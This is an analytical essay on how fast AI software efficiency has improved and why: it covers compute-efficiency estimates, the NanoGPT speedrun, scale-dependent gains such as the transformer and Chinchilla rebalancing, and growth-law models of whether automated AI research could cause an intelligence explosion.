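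Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the study's real dates and dataset sizes, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, so they show only that the bias could be large.

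The two later estimates suffer less from this problem because they measure the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe. But they rely on very few models. Ho and colleagues had three families of four models each, all from one company, and had to assume that compute improves other developers' models just as much.

### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have grown about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models have broadly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, an argument he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and choose material close to the tasks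 they care about. They also spend a lot on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some of the measured gain may also come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, tried to quantify the contribution of data. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2 model on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the reduction in tokens was about tenfold.

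But OpenAI had run through the same text many times, and models learn less from repeated text than from fresh text. It also probably chose a poor ratio of data to model size. Allowing for both, Gundlach suspects that better text alone saved a factor of 2 to 4. That is about 15% to 32% a year from 2019 to 2024, far too little to explain a tenfold yearly gain. Data may have contributed more on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, for which ordinary web text contains little relevant material.

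Distillation can also inflate the estimates, because analysts usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one it learned from. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their data and still estimated a sixfold gain per year. Distillation therefore can't explain the whole gain, unless many developers distilled their models without saying so.

Developers may also be training for the tests. If they choose data that resembles a popular benchmark, scores rise faster than general ability, which inflates the measured rate of progress. Even Karpathy's result could partly reflect this, because his educational text may happen to suit HellaSwag. Ho thinks the problem should lower the estimates only slightly, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, but he has no measurement to support that.

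### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest avoids several of these problems by fixing the data, the hardware and the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They can change the model's design, the training method and the code, but not the training text. The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes in May 2024.

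METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the record was about 86 seconds. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a team using AI to improve AI had lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Overall, the record time fell 35-fold in just over two years, with most of the speed-up in the first eight months.

| Period | Record, in minutes | Speed-up | Equivalent per year |
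|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 | 15 | 60 |
| February to July 2025 | about 3 throughout | almost none | about 1 |
| July to about October 2025 | 3.0 to 2.33 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.33 to 1.43 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 to 1.29 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The second row starts at about 3 minutes because a change in the timing rules added almost four seconds to the January record. From then until June 2026, the record got about 1.9 times faster per year on average, compared with 60 times before. The first 20 improvements on the baseline each cut the time by about 13% on average, and the next 56 by about 1.3%. The records don't include failed attempts or hours worked, so they don't show how much more effort each percentage point took.

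This is partly because contestants began with a large stock of published ideas. The baseline used a design from 2019, and the early records came mostly from updating it. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea, with help from an AI system. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster in total, adapted ideas 3 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. For example, the twelfth record cut training time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, largely by switching to a newly released tool for attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another.

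So the early pace mainly shows how fast people can apply five years of other people's research, and contestants could do that only once. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters during training. It cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, so all the later inventions together contributed only about another factor of 1.27.

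The contest also lost its organiser, Keller Jordan, who joined OpenAI around the time the record stalled near three minutes. He stopped contributing, and for a while he didn't review new entries. Progress had depended on who was taking part even before then. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024, and then the time fell from 24.9 to 5.03 minutes in under seven weeks.

The stall could instead mean that this target left little room for improvement. Gundlach expects the contest to run into such limits eventually, as other narrowly defined tasks do, and some steps that take a fixed time, such as loading data, take up a growing share of a run that lasts little more than a minute. But the way the stall ended suggests that a lack of room was not its main cause in 2025. Between July and about October the record fell by more than 20%. In the discussion under *How the NanoGPT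 Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one contestant claims credit for most of that improvement, calls the ideas "pretty surface level" and says they had studied language models for only six months, in their spare time. If a part-time newcomer could find such gains, they had probably been available for a while and too few people had been looking.

### Seven years of GPT-2

The slowdown looks less dramatic over a longer period. The speedrun began with a 2019 design, so Gundlach spreads its gains over 2019 to 2026 and finds that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the compute needed halves roughly every 17 months. This is about half the speed of the 2024 estimate, but much faster than the six-year halving time implied by Whitfill's factor of nine. The average pace since February 2025, 1.9 times a year, is slightly above this long-run rate, so the contest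 may have returned to normal after its first burst. Including better data and better use of data raises Gundlach's long-run figure to about 2.2 times a year.

Cunningham and colleagues report that training time fell 700-fold over the same years, or about 2.5 times a year. This figure is larger because it also includes ways to make the same chips run faster, such as less precise arithmetic. METR traces a figure of 707 to an analysis by Whitfill, who also estimates that the FLOP needed fell by 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Over seven years that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41, which leaves a factor of about 20 from running the chips faster.

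Gundlach estimates that running code faster yielded only a little over a twofold gain between 2019 and 2024, and about 1.1-fold during the speedrun, though he warns that his cost figures could be off by a factor of four. This disagreement matters for the future because there is limited room to make code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

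Karpathy's own comparison, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives a similar headline number for a different reason. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, and Karpathy can now train a slightly better model for about $73, a 600-fold saving. But computing power became roughly ten times cheaper over the period, so better software accounts for about a 60-fold saving, or a 1.8-fold improvement each year.

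### From one small model to the frontier

Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. In October 2024, Jordan used the contest's methods to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the contest's. The methods cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5, whereas the contest record at the time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2. But Jordan agrees that some of the other tricks probably work only on small models.

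Slower progress in the speedrun is good evidence that improvements get smaller when people keep working on the same problem. It is weak evidence about frontier progress, because frontier developers keep changing the problem. They train larger models, collect different data and add new stages of training, and in each new area the easy improvements are still available. For example, developers recently got a roughly tenfold saving on some tests from reasoning training, which the speedrun does not include. Progress could slow in every area and still stay fast overall if developers keep finding new areas, but the speedrun cannot show whether they will.

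More direct evidence from the frontier weakly suggests acceleration. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their capability scores, and the best fit placed it in April 2024. The leading scores rose by 0.35 points a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. More compute can raise the scores too, so faster growth in them doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in algorithms. But Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his newsletter post without much growth in training compute, which suggests that software was responsible.

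Estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, which makes it hard to be more precise. If analysts overestimate a new model's training compute by a factor of three, they will underestimate that year's software progress by the same factor. Progress of ten times a year would then look like 3.3, so progress at the frontier could slow considerably before anyone outside the laboratories could tell.

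## Did the gains come from new ideas or from more computing power?

Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if it saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Such improvements make yearly rates of algorithmic progress harder to interpret, because efficiency seems to rise whenever developers train with more compute, even in a year with no new ideas.

A method's reducible loss (the part above the irreducible minimum) tends to fall on a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. An improvement that always saves the same factor of compute shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the horizontal gap between the old and new lines, which is the factor of compute saved, widens as training compute grows.

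Suppose an old method needs 1,000 times more compute each time it halves its reducible loss. One new method needs a tenth of the old method's compute to reach any given loss. Another needs the same compute as the old method to reach the starting loss, but only 100 times more for each halving after that.

| Reducible loss | Old method (FLOP) | Parallel line (FLOP) | Saving | Steeper line (FLOP) | Saving |
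|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 | 10 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 10^18 | 10^17 | 10 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 10^21 | 10^20 | 10 | 10^19 | 100 |
| 1/8 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10 | 10^21 | 1,000 |

Someone who tried the steeper method only at 10^15 FLOP would see no benefit and might discard it. After three halvings, the same method saves a factor of 1,000.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They began with ablation experiments, swapping older components one at a time into a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

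Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of training steps saved less than 5%. The largest savings, a factor of about 1.9 each, came from replacing an older training algorithm, SGD, with Adam, and from better placement of the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

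Even these modest figures overstate the combined gain. The team also built a "Retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original, with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the Retro and modern transformers would differ by a factor of 3.43, but the measured factor was only 1.33. One plausible explanation is that modern components work well together, so swapping in an old one hurts a modern model more than it would hurt an older model.

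At this small scale, replacing an LSTM with the modern transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3. The team multiplied this by published estimates for three changes it had not tested: 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. The product is about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

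The team then trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and compared the slopes of their lines. The old and modern transformers had nearly parallel lines, so the refinements between them reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's line was clearly shallower, and the transformer's advantage over it grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's summary of the results.

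Between those two points, compute grew 30-fold and the advantage grew 4.1-fold. If both lines stay straight, the advantage is proportional to compute raised to the power log(4.1)/log(30), or about 0.42, so it grows 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The paper estimates that frontier training budgets grow 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and an analyst comparing the two could record 80% annual progress even if neither method had changed since 2017.

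Extending the same calculation to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2025 frontier, gives an advantage of about 18,000. Their own total, which rests on more of the data and includes other improvements, is 21,400:

| Change | Gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 846 | 2.9 | 68% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | nearly 10 | 1.0 | 23% |
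| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Together | 21,400 | 4.3 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is a fraction of the total gain measured in orders of magnitude. The last factor of 2.6 combines the factor of 1.33 from the refinements with the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The second-largest gain came from a change in how developers divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model and text should grow equally, so each would be 10 times larger. Later work traced the earlier advice to quirks of OpenAI's experiments, including the models'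 small size and a failure to count some of their parameters.

This error grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the two rules perform about equally near 10^20 FLOP. Above that, the old rule makes models increasingly too large for their data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting the error reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 frontier and nearly 10 at the 2025 frontier. Developers could make the correction only once, but the saving measured against the old rule will keep growing as training runs get larger.

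Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the measured advantages to 7.9 and 29, and the total at the 2023 frontier from 6,930 to 3,360. Their sensitivity checks give totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, so the revision affects the size of the gain much more than the explanation for it.

### If budgets stopped growing

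When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasingly large compute budgets. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. The comparison with ordinary transformers is more relevant to a developer judging whether next year's methods will beat this year's.

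Forethought used the paper's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which could happen only once. Excluding that switch and the rebalancing leaves a factor of 2.6 over eight years, or about 13% a year. That figure omits better data and post-training, so it understates total software progress, but it is far below the several-fold yearly gains in most estimates.

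If computing budgets stopped growing now, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stay at its current level, and much of the measured progress would stop. The constraint would be training compute rather than a ceiling on algorithms, since far better methods might still exist and new ideas might be as easy to find as before.

Both the idea and the added compute contributed to the transformer's gains. Developers who had kept the LSTM would have needed about six times as much compute to match the transformer at 10^15 FLOP, and hundreds or thousands of times as much at the frontier. Because the advantage grew with compute, no single division of the gain between the idea and the chips would be correct at every scale.

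It is harder to predict what would happen after a freeze on compute. Forethought describes two opposing effects. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress under a freeze would also be slow. But each new scale of training may open up ideas that are useless at smaller scales. A freeze at 10^32 FLOP might leave researchers with many such ideas to explore, and in that case the history of much smaller models would be a poor guide to how fast researchers could find them.

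### Which past advances needed large budgets?

A review of individual inventions supports the same conclusion as Gundlach's scaling runs, though with weaker evidence. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at both small and large scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt unless training uses a lot of compute. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago examined which methods developers used at which model sizes in successive GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models, then tested some of those methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

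In these tests, layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (the newer representation of word order) and FlashAttention, all compute-independent advances, together gave a 3.5-fold gain. FlashAttention speeds up a calculation on a chip without reducing its FLOP, so the combined figure probably mixes savings in operations with savings in time. The team relied mainly on published results for the compute-dependent group. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Josephson's article, attributes a gain of about 7-fold to mixture-of-experts models and 20- to 50-fold to the transformer.

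Josephson's rough judgement is that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. The team tested only small models and often classified a method by where developers had used it. The figures for the large gains also come mostly from the papers that introduced the methods, and Gundlach and colleagues found that such papers report much bigger savings than later comparisons do. For mixture-of-experts models, for example, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 2 or less.

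Josephson's category also includes advances that don't make the line on a plot of loss steeper. One is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs. Large models benefit greatly from this, but Josephson gives it a training gain of 1, meaning that it saves no training compute. An advance can therefore be useful only at scale and still contribute nothing to the measured fall in training compute.

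Josephson argues that large budgets also help researchers discover these advances, which may look worthless in small tests. Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The transformer partly supports Davidson's point, because its growing advantage over the LSTM was visible between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, millions of times below the frontier. A researcher could have noticed this trend from a series of small runs, though not from a single one.

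### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The weakest part of Gundlach's argument is its extrapolation from small experiments to frontier models. The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The conclusion concerns models trained with 10^23 FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude more. The team fitted its lines only to runs above 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's slope is based on runs spanning less than one order of magnitude of compute. Extending that line by six more orders of magnitude turns a small error in the slope into a very large error in the prediction.

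The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings at every size could narrow the gap or even change its slope.

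Results from 2017 provide a rough check on Gundlach's extrapolation, which puts the transformer's compute advantage that year at a factor of about 91. Using the original transformer paper's figures for machine translation, Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than its best rivals, which had used between about 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the task was different and some of the rivals weren't LSTMs, but they cannot confirm a several-hundredfold advantage at the frontier.

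There is better evidence that methods can change the slope at all. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that gain extra layers partway through training. At 10^20 FLOP, these needed 1.55 times less compute than standard transformers. The team then trained a model with eight times more compute than any run used to fit its curves. The loss matched the curve's prediction, and the compute advantage was 1.8 times. But the slope changed only slightly. Chen and colleagues project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP, so the advantage would grow by less than a factor of two over five orders of magnitude of compute. In Gundlach's measured range, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by more than that with each order of magnitude.

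Mixture-of-experts models may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treated the compute saving from these models as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree too much to settle the size of the saving, but if either is right that it grows, scale-dependent improvements contributed even more than Gundlach's table suggests.

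### Data, post-training and recent gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may have contributed more than any change to the transformer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tested public recipes for building and training a model, from 2019 to 2025, in combination with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were for transformers, so the factor of 3.7 fits Gundlach's finding that refinements since 2017 have saved little.

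Switching both the recipe and the text improved efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold expected if the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold had multiplied. The researchers measured ability with ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, which may favour some text collections over others.

It is also unclear whether the advantage of better text persists at the frontier. The article suggests that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when training used little compute but became counterproductive when it used very large amounts. If that holds generally, the savings from filtering shrink with scale, and experiments on small models overstate them. The article also points out that many model improvements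 matter because they stop large runs from failing or make them fit on the available hardware, a benefit that shows up little or not at all when small runs are compared.

It is even harder to tell whether the gains from post-training came from new ideas or from more computing power. Developers now train models to reason by rewarding them for correct answers, which works only if a model already gets some answers right. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this training has recently succeeded partly because language models became good enough to earn rewards often. If so, earlier growth in compute and data helped make the method useful. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the benefit of reasoning training depends strongly on scale, but says that nobody has measured how it changes with compute.

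Scale dependence cannot easily explain the recent gains made without much growth in training compute, because a steeper line produces new gains only as budgets rise. In his Epoch AI post, Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause. Better data could also make the line steeper, so the two explanations may overlap. Even so, gains at a roughly constant budget are evidence against the view that software progress would end if training runs stopped growing.

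Researchers could test the extrapolation directly with a larger experiment. They would train LSTMs and transformers with several amounts of compute, up to perhaps 10^21 FLOP, tune both carefully at each size, and predict the results of the largest runs from the smaller ones. If the gap kept growing about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, Gundlach's account would be much more secure. If the gap stopped growing around 10^18 FLOP, leaving the transformer with an advantage of about 100-fold, something else would have to explain most of the measured progress.

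To predict how a freeze on computing budgets would affect progress, researchers would also have to compare the complete recipes of recent years, including data and post-training, at one large fixed budget. They would need to test the models on difficult tasks as well as on loss, and count the compute used to generate data. If each year's recipe saved a lot of compute over the previous year's at that budget, it would mean that software can still improve quickly without bigger training runs. If the savings were small but larger budgets brought large gains, it would mean that recent progress has depended on buying more compute.

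## How quickly do improvements get harder to find?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*).

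An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises. Each machine may well be a better designer than the one before, but it also has a harder job, because earlier machines have already made the easiest improvements. If the difficulty rises fast enough, each new generation takes longer to design than the last, and there is no explosion.

Eth and Davidson demonstrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. The first doubling of the software's efficiency takes two papers and lets the same chips run two AI researchers. The next lets them run four. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

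| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if difficulty triples | Months | Papers needed if difficulty rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. When the difficulty triples, progress slows down even though each generation of software is better than the last. When it rises by half, the doublings come faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress would hold a steady pace if the difficulty doubled, because that would exactly cancel the doubling of the workforce. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, which only evidence can supply, about how quickly difficulty rises.

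### Research effort in other industries

In most of the economy, improvements seem to have quickly become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and other economists compared research effort with its results, both for particular technologies, such as computer chips and crops, and for the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they measured results by total factor productivity, or how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

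*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data for the whole economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. At those rates, effort grew nearly thirtyfold while productivity grew two and a half times. Dividing productivity's growth rate by that of research effort gives about 0.27 doublings of productivity for each doubling of effort, similar to the 0.32 that Bloom's team reported.

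These data are weaker evidence than they look, because effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily for 66 years, and two series that do this will match closely whether or not one causes the other. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model, they could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. Anyone who uses the figure of 0.32 therefore needs other reasons to believe that this measure of effort drives productivity.

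Computer chips have a very different record. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may be too high, because chips also got cheaper as factories grew and workers gained experience. But chips are also one of the best-known examples of a technology that needs more and more researchers to keep improving, so ideas can get much harder to find even when each doubling of effort still brings several doublings of performance.

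### A growth law for software

To apply this reasoning to AI, researchers use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of whole economies. In the version that Forethought uses for AI software, leaving out constants that only set the units, it is:

rate of software improvement = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^(1−α)

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the current level of software. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI system would.
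- R is the research input. It combines labour, L, with experiment compute, C, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.
- α is labour's share of the research input. If α is 0.5, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises R by 41%.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research can proceed in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling R would double the pace of progress. At 0.6, it raises the pace by only 52%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
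- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing the formula by S gives the percentage growth rate of software, a · R^λ · S^(−β). If β is 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate that a given research input can achieve by 16%.
- a is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The formula is also why economists can estimate returns by dividing growth rates. If software and research input both grow at steady percentage rates, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as S^β, so S doubles λ/β times whenever R doubles. In the American data, this ratio is about 0.3.

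When labour and compute both double, software doubles λ/β times. If only labour doubles, software doubles λα/β times, which is fewer because α is less than 1. The smaller number applies to an AI system improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought calls this number r, the returns to research, in its model. Erdil and colleagues use r for λ/β, so their estimates are not directly comparable with Forethought's.

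### When AI systems supply the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and experiment compute is fixed. Research labour is then proportional to S, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour on the same chips. Substituting S for L in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β).

Progress therefore speeds up if λα > β, or equivalently r > 1. If r = 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r < 1, progress keeps slowing down.

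Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so λα is 0.3 and r is 1.2. When software doubles, the extra AI labour speeds up research by 23%, but the next doubling requires 19% more work than the last. It therefore takes about 3% less time. If β were 0.5, r would be 0.6, and the next doubling would require 41% more work and take about 15% more time.

These small differences compound. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and its median guess is that full automation would initially make progress eight times faster. The first doubling would then take three-eighths of a month. The table is calculated from those figures, with r held constant.

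| Improvement in software | Time if r is 1.2 | Time if r is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |
| A millionfold | 5.5 months | 3.2 years |
| A billionfold | 7.1 months | 13 years |

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. The doublings lengthen more quickly in this example than in Forethought's model because Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work. Whether progress accelerates depends on r alone, but how sharply it accelerates or slows also depends on λα.

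An observer might not notice when r rises above 1. At Forethought's medians, software would have to improve 32-fold before the doubling time fell by 16%, and current measurements of software progress are much too rough to detect so small a change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same point with a different model, which compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. Progress amplifies itself when the first effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing which effect is larger, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that r is above 1.

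### Why the model needs a ceiling

If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 0.97 times as long as the last. If the first took three-eighths of a month, infinitely many doublings would fit into about eleven months, and software would become infinitely good. That is impossible on a finite stock of chips, and because the growth law has no ceiling, Forethought had to add one.

Forethought made r fall by the same amount with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. The median distance to the ceiling in the simulation is eleven orders of magnitude, an estimate based mainly on comparisons with human learning. If r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero over that distance, it drops below 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude, so progress would start to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

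By the same arithmetic, the pace before that point would peak only about 12% above its starting level, or about 25% above it if each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as it does elsewhere in Forethought's paper. At the median values, nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback mostly keeps that speed from fading for a while.

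Nobody has evidence that r would fall evenly. Forethought acknowledges that it could fall much sooner, perhaps because large improvements need enormous experiments, or stay near its starting value until software was within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. Software would cover the first ten of the eleven orders of magnitude in less than a year if r stayed at 1.2 throughout, but would take decades at least if r fell evenly from the start.

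### What the simulation found

Forethought ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32 times, r from 0.4 to 3.6, the distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and λα from 0.15 to 0.6. The results are probabilities that software improvements alone would pack several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
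|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means the total gain developers have recently made per year from software and computing power together. Forethought attributes half of that gain to each, so fitting three years of progress into one through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

Much of the 57% comes directly from the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress became six times faster and stayed that fast for a year, it would produce three years' worth of AI progress without any further acceleration. In Forethought's distribution, the chance of a speed-up of at least six times is 60%, close to the simulated result. The value of r matters more for the chance of ten years' progress in one, which without further acceleration would require a twentyfold speed-up lasting all year.

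The size of the initial speed-up is also a judgement. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in labour. Five AI researchers answered a survey about the effect. Their direct estimates implied that software progress would become about ten times faster, but their estimates of the separate causes of a speed-up implied 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median of eight, partly because less capable AI systems may already have made the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives.

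Allowing for the time needed to train each new generation of AI barely changed Forethought's results. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also used a higher median for r and a more distant ceiling. Forethought warns readers to take at most one significant figure of any result seriously.

### Estimates of r

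Most estimates of the returns to software research come from Erdil and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises their results. Eth and Davidson collected the estimates and added rough figures of their own. The table includes the American economy and computer hardware for comparison.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Doublings of output per doubling of effort |
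|---|---|---|
| American economy | Researchers | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Programmers and computer science graduates | about 4 |
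| Computer hardware | Research spending | 5 to 7 |

The chess estimate uses by far the best data among the software fields. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change by having versions of it play each other. Erdil and colleagues had about 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, along with a daily count of completed tests. They converted gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Their estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

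Even this estimate only measures how Stockfish responds to more experimentation, whereas the threshold for self-improving AI depends on how software responds to more labour when experiment compute stays fixed. The two differ slightly because each test is an experiment, and the number of tests depends on the available computing power as well as on how many ideas people have.

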